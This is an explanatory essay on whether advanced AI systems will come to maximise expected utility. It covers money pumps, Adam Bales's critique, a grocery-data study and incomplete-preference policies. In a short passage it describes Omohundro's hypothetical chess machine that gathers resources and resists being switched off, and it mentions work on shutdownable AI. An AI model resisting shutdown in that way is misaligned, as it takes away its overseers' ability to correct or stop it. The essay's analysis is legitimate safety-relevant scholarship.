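# Do the costs of maximising expected utility outweigh the benefits for advanced AI systems?

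## What it means to maximise expected utility, and why AI systems might

In economics and much of philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that follows it scores each possible outcome by how desirable it is, weights that score by how likely the outcome is, and picks the act with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern mathematical form in the 1940s, and economists have since used it to model consumers, firms and investors. Since about 2008, some writers on artificial intelligence have used it to predict how highly capable AI systems will behave. They argue that such a system, whatever its architecture, will end up behaving like a maximiser of expected utility, because a suitable series of trades can lead any other agent into a certain loss.

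In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, disputed the forecast. He argued that full protection from such losses has fairly little value and substantial drawbacks, so nobody should expect the pressure to build capable systems to produce it. Whether he is right depends on exactly what a system would gain by accepting those drawbacks.

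### The formula, and behaving as if one used it

Take a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, which is Bales's own starting example. Weighting each payoff by its chance gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected value of £3. To get from this sum to expected utility (EU), replace the money with utility, a number for how desirable the agent finds an outcome, since money is rarely all that matters. Then replace the objective chances, which an agent seldom knows, with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a*:

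EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) · U(*s*, *a*), summing over every state *s* in *S*

*S* is the set of ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in state *s*, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* and the world is in *s*. Suppose someone thinks rain is 80% likely and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. For them, getting wet has a utility of 0, staying dry with both hands free 10, and staying dry while carrying an umbrella 7. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking it yields 7 in either weather, so an expected utility maximiser would take it. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling all the utilities or adding a million to each would change no decision.

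An agent can fit this formula without doing any of the arithmetic. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend who cares only about how many lives he saves. Robert finds it taboo to put a price on a life and never does so. He just shuffles the spending about until he can find no way to save anyone more. If he succeeds, his choices will look like those of a man with a price. Perhaps he has taken every option that cost less than $500,000 a life and refused every one above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between. An observer could put his price at $510,000 or at $590,000 and be equally right, since there is no such figure in Robert's head. (The shuffling may still have been hard work.)

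Bales adopts this "as if" reading because he wants to predict what AI systems will do, and their inner workings make no difference to that. On this reading, an EU maximiser is any agent whose choices always have the highest expected utility for some fixed utility and probability function. Steve Omohundro, the computer scientist who first made the argument about AI, went further in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), predicting that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions. The weaker "as if" claim is easier to defend and is enough to predict behaviour.

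### Four conditions on preferences

An as-if maximiser may contain no utility function to inspect, so we have to use its preferences to test whether it maximises expected utility. Bales interprets preferences behaviourally, so an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. A and B are prospects, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, "80% wet, 20% dry" is one prospect and "certainly dry" is another. He uses four axioms.

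- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a bicycle and a holiday may rank them either way or find them equally good, but may not find them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water.
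- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse. A person who prefers £10 to £5 and £5 to nothing would give up a sure £5 for a 99% chance of £10, say, and keep it if the chance were 1%.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise. Whoever prefers an apple to a banana prefers a coin flip for an apple to a coin flip for a banana.

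According to a representation theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms will behave as if it had some credence function and some utility function and always chose the act with the highest expected utility. The theorem does not specify the utility function or establish whether an agent that breaks an axiom is worse off for it.

### The money pump

Violating transitivity is the plainest case in which an agent's preferences can leave it worse off. An agent might prefer a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. If it starts with an apple, it will pay a trader a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for the original apple. It then has the same apple and three pence less, and if its preferences stay the same, the trader can repeat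 the cycle.

A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it with a guaranteed loss. An agent is exploitable if the structure of its preferences leaves it open to a money pump. This meaning is much narrower than the ordinary one, and does not cover lying about the carrot or stealing it.

An agent with circular preferences can lose resources even without a trader to exploit it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, wasting time and energy. The argument assumes that the agent steadily prefers more money to less, or more of the time and fuel that stand in for money, and that its preferences between the cities are strong enough to act on. It doesn't settle what the agent should want,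 because any of the six strict rankings of the three cities would stop the circling.

The money pump for independence requires a more contrived setup. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. This is a version of the Allais paradox, and no utility function fits both choices. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice means that U($1m) is greater than 0.9 × U($5m). The second means that 0.5 × U($1m) is less than 0.45 × U($5m). Doubling both sides gives U($1m) less than 0.9 × U($5m), which contradicts the first inequality.

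*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a coin and a switch to show how this pattern loses money. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets nothing. If it lands tails, the agent gets either the certain million or the 90% chance of five million, depending on a switch that starts on the million. Before the toss, the agent is effectively choosing between a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of five million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent is now choosing between a certain million and a 90% chance of five million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. If it had left the switch alone, it would have saved a penny on heads and two on tails.

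Writers on AI often conflate the representation theorem with the money pumps, which are a different kind of result. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes theorems showing that some alternative beats an inconsistent agent's strategy outright from theorems that map consistent choices onto a mathematical structure. In his talk, Omohundro presented a single "expected utility theorem", according to which an agent must behave as an EU maximiser or be open to exploitation. That conclusion requires both the representation theorem and a working money pump against violations of each axiom.

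### From money pumps to a forecast about AI

Even a full set of money pumps would not show what any AI system will be like. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, objects that inconsistent agents can be exploited, but this does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become consistent. Many flaws persist even though they harm the agent, so the argument needs a reason to think this one will disappear.

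Omohundro argued that self-improvement could push AI systems towards maximising expected utility. Competitors in markets and rival species in evolution punish only the irrational behaviour they are currently exploiting. An AI system that examines its own structure could consider every vulnerability it might have, and would have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". Yudkowsky's argument, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, doesn't require the system to care about rationality. An agent that has spent $150 on three taxi rides and ended where it began may recognise the waste and change its behaviour. If it doesn't, its programmers may correct it, or a training process that rewards results will favour versions of the agent that stay put. Yudkowsky expected optimisation to remove such behaviour where this is possible "at a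 reasonable computational cost", and he granted that perfect consistency takes too much computation for any agent with limited computing power. He therefore concluded only that sufficiently optimised agents would appear coherent to humans. If human observers could predict a large inconsistency in advance, the system could also find it without too much computation and would benefit from removing it.

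Both people who developed the argument qualified it to allow for the costs of maximising expected utility. Bales asked how much this qualification weakens the argument.

Bales first recast the argument as three premises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems at least roughly comparable to humans across creative, scientific, economic and other cognitive work. The first, Exploitability, is that a money pump exists against violations of each of the four axioms. The second, Avoidance, is that AGI will not be exploitable. If the first two hold, AGI will satisfy the axioms, and by the representation theorem it will behave as an EU maximiser. The third, Informativeness, is that knowing this would help people make useful predictions about what AGI will do. The formal conclusion does not depend on Informativeness, but would be of little use without it.

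Bales rejects all three. Exploitability fails, or at least lacks support, because nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. Informativeness fails because, as it stands, the claim that a system maximises expected utility is empty. He attacks Avoidance by comparing the costs and benefits of maximising expected utility.

The case for Avoidance rests on optimisation pressure, meaning the work, selection and resources that go into making a system more capable. Researchers will do much of this work, developers and markets will select for capable systems, and AI itself will help by generating training data and finding better algorithms. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this pressure should tend to remove exploitability. Bales accepts that the pressure will plausibly leave AGI less exploitable than it would otherwise be, but doubts that it will remove exploitability entirely.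 Immunity to money pumps helps only where somebody would actually run one, and a determined adversary can usually cheat or coerce instead. Acquiring the immunity takes effort that could have improved the system in other ways, adds a computational burden, and can give a successor system preferences that the system designing it does not share. Bales says that the costs "plausibly" outweigh the benefits, and infers that optimisation pressure will not produce full immunity.

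Inferring what will happen from what would be beneficial assumes that the pressure to change roughly matches the benefit. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), whose primary author is Katja Grace, lists the conditions under which the threat of loss would lead a system to change itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make fixing it a priority. The system must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because every exchange was a good one. Finally, it must be able to alter its own preferences. Similar conditions apply to developers who might alter them. If any condition fails, the inconsistency can persist even when it would be worth removing, so Bales's conclusion could be true for reasons unrelated to his comparison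 of costs and benefits.

Bales suggests that a defender of the forecast can drop the continuity axiom and use a less demanding formal model. His objection to Avoidance would still apply, because the revised argument also has to assume that AGI will avoid exploitation, and avoiding exploitation still has downsides.

### Why the description of outcomes matters

All of this assumes that the apple at the end of the fruit cycle is the same outcome as the apple at the beginning. Bales points out that the agent might instead distinguish outcomes by time, assigning more utility to a banana at time 1 than to an apple at time 1, more to a carrot at time 2 than to a banana at time 2, and more to an apple at time 3 than to a carrot at time 3. These preferences contain no cycle. The agent that paid three pence to end up with its original apple would have valued each of its three purchases above the price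 and maximised expected utility throughout.

We can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility by assigning positive utility to each action the agent takes and zero to everything else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 with the example of a robot that only twitches. Bales cites him for it, along with a 2019 essay by Richard Ngo. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a more familiar example. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not necessarily been money-pumped, because they may simply value the trip.

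Unless this result can be blocked, there are no costs and benefits to compare. If every possible pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, being a maximiser has no cost, because it rules out no behaviour. Even a stone is a maximiser, and it does no computation. There is also no benefit, since no agent is exploitable if outcomes can be described so that each of its losses is a payment for something it wanted. The costs Bales identifies, and the protection from exploitation he weighs them against, exist only relative to a fixed list of which outcomes count as the same.

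Two replies try to limit the force of this objection. The *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* concedes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to whatever its behaviour actually causes. But it argues that if an observer has good reason to model something as an EU maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to that observer. That seems right, and there is no benefit in modelling a stone this way. Grace's reply, on the AI Impacts page, is that an AI system with anything like preferences will probably begin by caring about fairly normal things, such as money, points or clicks. A process that makes the system more consistent will probably leave it with a tidier version of the same concerns, and is unlikely to make it care about one exact sequence of movements. Neither reply shows that the mathematics alone implies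 goal-directed behaviour, because both add information about which utility functions are plausible.

Bales proposes limiting the utility functions that one may attribute to AGI. If the permitted functions must assign the same value to an apple at time 3 as to an apple at time 1, the fruit trader is inconsistent again, and calling an agent a "maximiser" rules out some behaviour. He adds that the probability function needs limits too, since an observer who can attribute any beliefs to the agent can make almost any choice count as maximising. One might assume, for example, that AGI will be fairly well calibrated.

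The limits have to describe the systems that people will actually build, so setting them requires knowledge of what AGI will be like. The original argument was attractive because it seemed to need hardly any such knowledge. Bales suggests two ways to get some. If AGI descends recognisably from current techniques, studying current systems may show what sort of utility function fits them. Or there may be general reasons to expect simple functions, perhaps because they are easier to compute with or because successful agents tend to be biased towards simplicity. Neither approach is secure, and even a well-founded limit might rule out only behaviour that nobody was worried about. Alarming predictions require a further assumption about the function's scope. Bales gives the example of a function that assigns one unit of utility to each game of chess won, with no restriction on where, when or how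 many, which might give a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running. Omohundro's talk featured such a chess machine, one that resists anyone who tries to switch it off. The danger in that example comes mostly from the open-ended goal and rather little from the axioms.

A more modest limit on how outcomes are described is enough for comparing costs. It restricts outcomes to ordinary things such as money, goods, places and finished tasks, and leaves out dates and routes unless there is some independent reason to think they matter. Applying it still takes some judgement, because the traveller will count as inconsistent for enjoying Paris if a description leaves out too much, and the fruit trader will count as consistent if it includes everything.

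### The comparison at issue

The costs of maximising expected utility depend on what it is compared with, and the wrong comparison can settle the question in advance. An EU maximiser looks better than an agent that spends all day paying for taxis in a circle, even if maximising has large costs. Capable systems are unlikely to behave like that agent, since developers and training would remove such visible waste first. The serious alternative is a partly consistent system, which avoids the losses it is likely to meet without making the rest of its preferences fully consistent. It could do this by approximating a maximiser or by giving up one of the axioms.

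The question is whether strict maximisation would give a capable AI system enough further protection and performance to justify the further computation, development effort and loss of flexibility. Strict maximisation means choosing as an EU maximiser in every possible choice, not just the likely ones. The system in question has preferences over ordinary outcomes and already has the consistency that is useful and easy to achieve. The answer bears on what optimisation pressure will produce, which is a separate question from what an ideally rational agent would do. Optimisation pressure might never turn a system into a strict maximiser, even if the system would be better off as one were the change to have no drawbacks.

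## What protection from exploitation is worth

An agent that would pay a penny for each swap from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple loses nothing until somebody offers it the swaps. Bales begins his case against the value of full protection with this point. The value of such protection depends on how likely somebody is to exploit the agent through a cycle of trades like this, how much they would take, and how much of that they could have taken by other means.

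### What an adversary needs

To take money from an agent with circular preferences, a trader has to know that the preferences are circular, and in which direction. The trader must also be willing to exploit them and have the goods to trade. Bales gives the example of an AI system with exploitable preferences about owning a rare mineral. Someone without access to the mineral can't exploit those preferences, however well they understand them.

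The same conditions apply to inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain is 50% likely. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it spends £1.10 and gets back £1, because exactly one ticket will pay out. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee a loss.

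The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, which Bales cites, lists several reasons why the guaranteed loss may never happen. A clever bookmaker may not turn up, and the agent can refuse to bet if one does. Finding the right bets may require knowledge of a very complicated logical truth. A bookmaker could also take the opposite side by mistake, buying both tickets from the agent for £1.10 and giving it a sure profit of 10p. The danger is greatest when the agent has to quote odds and accept bets at them, against an opponent trying to make as much money as possible.

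Competition can protect an agent with exploitable preferences, even though it might seem to make such opponents common. Riley Harris, summarising Bales's paper, calls it natural to assume that a competitive environment will force AI systems to avoid exploitable preferences. But in *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) modelled a competitive economy in which consumers may hold any beliefs about their own future behaviour, and their preferences need only treat each period separately. They found that competition protects these consumers from many kinds of exploitation that a monopolist could practise, because it removes the profit from them. In the fruit example, if one trader charges a penny for a swap that costs almost nothing to make, another can charge less. This gives some protection to a system that buys from many suppliers, but very little to one that depends on a single supplier.

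Even an adversary who meets every condition may not need a money pump to exploit an agent. Bales points out that people seldom take advantage of each other through the structure of their preferences. Exploitative employers rely on economic power and sometimes on violence, fraudsters supply false information, and successful investors know more than the people they trade with. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is still vulnerable to all of this. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* warns bookmakers that anyone who will buy or sell a bet at the same price is likely to lose to customers who know more about the event. Prices of 60p for a bet on rain and 40p for a bet on no rain are perfectly consistent, but a customer with a better forecast will still make money from the bookmaker who offers them.

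Immunity to money pumps therefore saves only the part of the loss that fraud and other methods can't reach.

### An illustrative estimate

Bales doesn't put numbers on these conditions, but some invented ones show how they combine. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a potential adversary learns of the exploitable pattern. Given that, there is a 0.5 chance that the adversary wants to use it, and given both, a 0.2 chance that the adversary has the goods and access to do so. The pump would take £1 million, but the adversary could get 70% of that by other means, which leaves 0.3 of the loss for immunity to prevent. The protection is then worth

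0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × £1,000,000 × 0.3 = £3,000

Doubling any one of these inputs doubles the answer, so the inputs that matter most are those whose estimates could be furthest off. The table shows how the answer changes when each input rises to its maximum and the others stay the same.

| Input | Assumed value | Value of protection at the input's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an adversary knows the pattern | 0.1 | £30,000 |
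| Chance that the adversary is willing | 0.5 | £6,000 |
| Chance that the adversary is able | 0.2 | £15,000 |
| Share of the loss not obtainable by other means | 0.3 | £10,000 |
| Size of the loss | £1 million | No maximum |

The adversary's willingness to exploit a weakness matters least, since even certainty would only double the result. Of the probabilities, the chance that the adversary knows about the weakness matters most, but the size of the loss could matter more. These two are likely to rise together, because people will look harder for weaknesses in a system that controls a lot of money. With a 0.5 chance of discovery and a £10 million loss, the protection is worth £150,000.

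On the other hand, £1 million is a lot to lose to a money pump. At a penny a swap, losing that much would take 100 million swaps, and the system would have to keep paying throughout without its owners stepping in. Fewer swaps would be enough only if the system would pay much more for each one.

Some jobs raise several of the inputs at once. An automated bookmaker publishes its prices, attracts customers who want to profit from them, and deals with anyone who has money. If all three chances are 1 and the other inputs stay the same, consistency is worth £300,000. This gives the bookmaker a strong reason to make its published prices consistent, but no reason to have consistent preferences about minerals. It can partly ensure that its prices are consistent by checking that the prices of a bet and its opposite add up to £1.

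For the same reason, even £3,000 is too high an estimate of what strict maximisation adds if the alternative is a partly consistent system that already avoids the most likely money pumps. Some policies would also let a system avoid sure losses without satisfying every axiom.

### Money pumps in the supermarket

Economists have measured how much money a trader could extract from ordinary shoppers, which gives some idea of how large the loss realistically is. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) used 104 weeks of checkout records, starting in June 1991, for 494 households at four grocery stores in a large city in the American Midwest. They grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce the effect of stocking up in one week, then looked for purchases that no single, stable utility function could explain.

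In a simple case of the pattern they were looking for, a household buys three packets of coffee and one of cereal when coffee costs £2 and cereal £1. Later, when coffee costs £1 and cereal £2, it buys one packet of coffee and three of cereal. Each time it spends £7 when it could have bought the other basket for £5, so it seems to prefer the first basket to the second and the second to the first. A trader who knew this in advance could buy each basket when it cost £5 and sell it to the household when it would pay £7, making £4 in all.

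In general, if a household buys basket *x* at prices *p* and basket *x′* at prices *p′*, and the two choices conflict in this way, the trader's profit is

*p* · (*x* − *x′*) + *p′* · (*x′* − *x*)

where the dot means multiplying each quantity by its price and adding up. Dividing the profit by what the household spent on the baskets gives the money pump index. In the coffee example it is £4 out of £14, or about 29%. For longer cycles the sum simply has more terms.

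Of the 494 households, 396 made inconsistent choices at some point. The index averaged about 6%, much lower than in the coffee example. This amounts to $12.80 of the average monthly food spending of $213. Only a few households had an index above 10%.

The 6% applies only to spending in the periods that make up an inconsistent cycle. Among households with any inconsistency, the median was two conflicting pairs of periods out of a possible 325. If those two pairs cover four different periods, 6% of the spending in those periods is a little under 1% of the household's food budget for the two years. This estimate is rough, but it is a better guide to the total at risk than the 6%.

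Even that much may not reflect real inconsistency. The records had shelf prices, but some customers paid less because they used coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors of that size could account for the violations and couldn't reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. They acknowledge that the test tends to miss real violations, but even when they cut the assumed error to a fifth of its estimated size, only about 5% of the violations looked too large to be errors.

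The figure may also be too low for an agent facing a real adversary. The study used the prices shops happened to charge, and an adversary who could choose the prices might extract more. When simulated households with the same prices and budgets divided their spending at random, only three or four in 494 broke the rules, so those prices don't test any shopper very thoroughly. The amount also depends on what counts as maximising. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump that correspond to two notions of utility maximisation, so a sum of money measures how far a shopper is from one particular kind of maximiser.

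Nobody ran these money pumps. Echenique and colleagues call their trader "a fictional character", and they take no position on whether real traders would drive inconsistent consumers out of a market. Their result is therefore the size of the possible loss, which still has to be multiplied by the chance that somebody causes it. AI systems may be more or less consistent than shoppers in the 1990s, but a system about as consistent as these households would have to handle more than £100 million before a trader could extract £1 million from it.

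### Waste with no adversary

The estimate so far includes only what an adversary would take. Defenders of the forecast can reply that inconsistent choices waste resources even without an adversary. Suppose one hospital department spends £10,000 for each life it saves and another spends £50,000. Moving £50,000 from the second to the first would save five more lives in the first and one fewer in the second, so the hospital would save four more lives on the same budget.

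This is the reasoning behind the example of Robert, the hospital administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. If no single price per life fits his choices, he could have saved more people by allocating the same money differently. In another of the essay's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples for nothing. The people she traded with needn't have known her preferences or intended to exploit her.

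Paying different prices to save a life isn't always wasteful. Robert may have $4 million left when one option would save 15 lives for $5 million. He can't afford it, so he may reasonably spend the $4 million on saving eight people, at a higher price per life. Or the hospital may value a child's life at five times an elderly person's. If the department that pays £50,000 per life treats children and the one that pays £10,000 treats the elderly, those prices are right by the hospital's own standards, and moving money between the departments would make things worse.

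Where there is real waste, though, consistency is worth much more. In the estimate above, the conditions on the adversary and the possibility of other methods reduced a £1 million loss by 99.7%, but those reductions don't apply to waste. A system that spends £1 million a year and wastes 1% of it loses £10,000 a year, more than three times the value of protection from adversaries in the original estimate.

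Bales answers this in a footnote. He accepts that events can lead an agent into a bad series of choices without an exploiter, but says this justifies immunity only to the kinds of exploitability that are likely to arise naturally. An adversary could target any exploitable preference, whereas ordinary events expose only those the agent happens to act on. The hospital gains by comparing the departments it has, but not by working out consistent prices for departments it will never open.

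This is a strong answer about strict maximisation. But a system may not acquire even the limited immunity, because waste can be hard to notice. Each department may look well run on its own, with the waste visible only when somebody compares them. In a complicated enough system, people may never see it. Training that rewards results could still favour the less wasteful version without anyone knowing why, but only if the difference is large enough to show up in the results. So avoiding waste is a strong reason for consistency in choices that a system makes often or with a lot at stake, but adds little reason for it elsewhere.

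### When the adversary is an AI system

The case for protecting every preference therefore rests mainly on adversaries, and those adversaries may be unlike human traders. In another footnote, Bales says he hasn't explored whether AI systems would exploit each other differently from how humans do, but he notes that an adversary with access to a system's source code might find some kinds of exploitation easier.

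Access of this kind would mostly raise the chance of discovery, the probability with the most room to rise. An adversary with a working copy of a system could offer it millions of trades in private until it found a cycle. If a company sells access to many identical copies, the adversary might not need to steal one. It could test its offers on some copies and use the successful offers on the rest. Repeating the trades would also be quick. At a thousand trades a second, the 100 million penny swaps needed to take £1 million would last about 28 hours.

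Suppose, then, that the chance of discovery rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the chance that the adversary can run the pump rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With the other inputs unchanged, the protection would be worth £81,000, or 27 times the original estimate. But an adversary that can experiment on a copy can look for effective lies as easily as for circular preferences. If it could get 90% of the money by deception, the value would fall to £27,000.

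Better security against deception and theft would instead make immunity to money pumps more valuable. A money pump consists of trades that the system accepts willingly, so measures against fraud might not stop it, and an adversary with no other method left would have more reason to use it. If an adversary could obtain only 10% of the loss by other means, immunity would be worth £243,000. Bales's point about substitutes therefore weakens as developers make systems harder to cheat.

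These figures are as invented as the original £3,000, but they show that AI adversaries could plausibly raise the value of protection by a factor of ten or more. Such adversaries could also make it worth protecting preferences that no human would think to test. Even so, a system needs protection only from pumps that an adversary can find at a cost below the expected profit. In the supermarket study, just 26 shopping periods gave about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, too many to check them all, so Echenique and colleagues checked only those with up to four steps. Yet the 325 two-step cycles caught 395 of the 396 households they identified as inconsistent. If AI systems are similar, an adversary could find most exploitable systems with a short search, and a developer could run the same search first.

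## Avoiding sure loss without satisfying every axiom

A developer can find and fix money pumps one at a time. Some agents may be able to avoid every sure loss at once while still violating at least one axiom. If so, becoming an EU maximiser would give them no further protection against sure loss, and the benefit in Bales's comparison would shrink again.

### A penny to avoid any chance of disaster

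Continuity is the obvious place to look, since nobody has produced a money pump against it. The nearest thing is an argument that Bales takes from a 2022 book on money pumps by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Imagine a delivery system and three outcomes: the parcel arrives early (A), the parcel arrives on time (B), or the van kills someone (C). The system prefers A to B and B to C. It also prefers a certain B to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. This breaks continuity, which requires some gamble between A and C to be better than B. Writing X ≻ Y to mean that the system prefers X to Y, the argument runs:

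1. A ≻ B ≻ C.
2. B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C for every probability p between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
3. A ≻ A− ≻ B, where A− is A with a penny taken away. This assumes that a penny matters less to the system than the difference between early and on time.
4. A− ≻ pA + (1 − p)C for every p, from steps 2 and 3 by transitivity.

A system that faces the gamble will therefore pay a penny to avoid it, whether the chance of a death is 10%, 0.1% or one in a trillion. No EU maximiser with a finite utility for C would pay however small the chance. If the system measured utility in pounds, paying a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million chance would make sense only if C were at least £10,000 worse than A. For a one-in-a-trillion chance the figure is £10 billion, and it grows without limit as the chance shrinks. Bales calls the pattern only "quasi-exploitation"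 because the system suffers no guaranteed loss: it gives up a penny and avoids a real chance of a death.

He doubts that AI systems would avoid it. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It could then assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and pay a fixed sum to avoid any chance of that. An adversary still wouldn't find it easy to rob such a system. If someone promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider that the person could be lying, and that there is plausibly a better way to pursue infinite value with the money.

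This answers the worry about adversaries better than the worry about waste. Almost everything a delivery company does slightly changes the chance of a fatal accident, so a system with these preferences would let those tiny differences decide nearly every choice, and might never send out a van. Its owners would presumably correct that in order to get parcels delivered, and a large finite penalty for deaths would be enough.

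Giving up continuity also does little to weaken the forecast. Bales thinks it worth considering whether to keep the axiom as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that the threat of exploitation would force agents to satisfy it. In models that drop it, an agent can have a ranked list of utilities and use the second only to break ties in the first. Such an agent still closely resembles an EU maximiser, though one that violates completeness may not.

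### The bicycle and the holiday

Suppose an agent can't rank a bicycle against a holiday. If it were indifferent between them, adding £10 to either one would make it prefer that one. If its preferences are incomplete, it may still be unable to rank them after the £10 is added, even though it prefers the bicycle plus £10 to the bicycle alone.

The agent starts with the bicycle, and a trader offers the holiday in exchange. The agent has no preference between them, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the bicycle in exchange for the holiday and £10, and the agent may accept that too, leaving it with its original bicycle and £10 less. Unlike the fruit trader, this agent has no preference that makes it accept either trade, so it loses the £10 only if it happens to accept both.

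The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that let people shut them down, has a policy that blocks this pump. He restated it in the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, a 2023 essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell. An agent following the policy never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Swapping the bicycle for the holiday counts as turning down the bicycle. The bicycle less £10 is strictly worse than the bicycle, so the agent refuses the second swap and keeps the holiday. Refusing doesn't violate its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the bicycle less £10 to the holiday.

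The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent has some foresight. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which it can't rank against X. The policy requires Z, which is a problem only if the agent prefers Y to Z. But then X would be better than Y and Y better than Z, so by transitivity X would be better than Z, which contradicts the assumption that the agent can't rank them. If every remaining option is worse than X, an agent that foresaw this would not have turned X down.

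Foresight also prevents missed gains. Suppose an agent with the bicycle can swap it for the holiday, and then swap the holiday for the bicycle plus £10. An agent that trades only for things it strictly prefers will keep the bicycle and miss the £10. Under a broader version of the policy, which Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, the agent rejects any sequence of trades if another available sequence ends in something it prefers. It chooses arbitrarily among the remaining sequences.

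In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen gives a formal rule of this kind, Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proves what it achieves. The agent first discards plans that are unacceptable by its current preferences. Among the rest, it avoids any plan that was strictly worse than another from an earlier point of view. The order of these steps matters when something unexpected happens. Suppose the holiday company goes bust, leaving the agent with nothing, and a dealer then offers it the bicycle for £10. Taken literally, Thornley's policy forbids both buying the bicycle and having nothing, because the agent once turned down the bicycle for free. Under Petersen's rule, the agent discards the option of having nothing at the first step, so it buys the bicycle.

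Petersen distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences force on it from losses that they only permit. An agent without circular preferences avoids forced losses even if it never looks ahead, as long as it knows what each option leads to. To avoid permitted losses and missed gains as well, it has to plan. Petersen proves that agents using the rule can avoid both, including when outcomes are uncertain. Like EU maximisers, they can still go wrong if they have false beliefs about what will happen.

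### Memory, copies and unknown trades

All this requires the agent to keep a list of the options it has turned down, but the list needn't grow with every offer. The agent can delete any option that is worse than another on the list, because the better one rules out everything the deleted one did. If it also keeps only one option from any group it finds equally good, the list is never longer than the largest set of options it can't rank against each other.

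Sharing the record between copies of a system is harder. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies. A trader gives one copy a holiday in exchange for a bicycle, then gives another copy the bicycle in exchange for the holiday and £10. The second copy never turned down a bicycle, so it has no reason to refuse, and the company loses £10. Copies with the same complete preferences over the company's holdings would avoid this loss without needing to communicate. This is an advantage of a utility function, and it matters most against adversaries who can experiment on many copies.

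Gustafsson defends the completeness pump by arguing that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, so options it has already passed up should not matter. On this view, an agent with the holiday may accept the bicycle minus £10 whether or not it once owned the bicycle. This has some appeal as a principle of rationality, since few people admire someone who refuses to sell a house merely because they turned down an offer last year. But it is a weak forecast of how AI systems will behave, because developers can build a system whose choices depend on its history, and training can produce one, whether or not that system counts as rational.

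Sticking to a plan can protect even agents that break independence, though with a greater drawback. The agent described earlier moves a switch to the gamble before a coin toss and back to the certain million afterwards. If it resolves in advance to move the switch once and leave it there, it spends one penny and gets the gamble it wanted. But if the coin lands tails, it must keep the gamble when it would by then prefer the million. Thornley points out that agents with incomplete preferences are better off here, because their earlier plan only has to settle choices where they prefer neither option.

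Wentworth objected that agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat possible offers as a gamble. If there is an even chance that someone will later exchange the holiday for the bicycle plus £10, taking the holiday now is a gamble between keeping the holiday and getting the bicycle plus £10. The agent may be unable to rank this gamble against the bicycle it has, and so may keep the bicycle. Another participant thought this a mistake, because the result of swapping would be either better than the bicycle or unranked against it.

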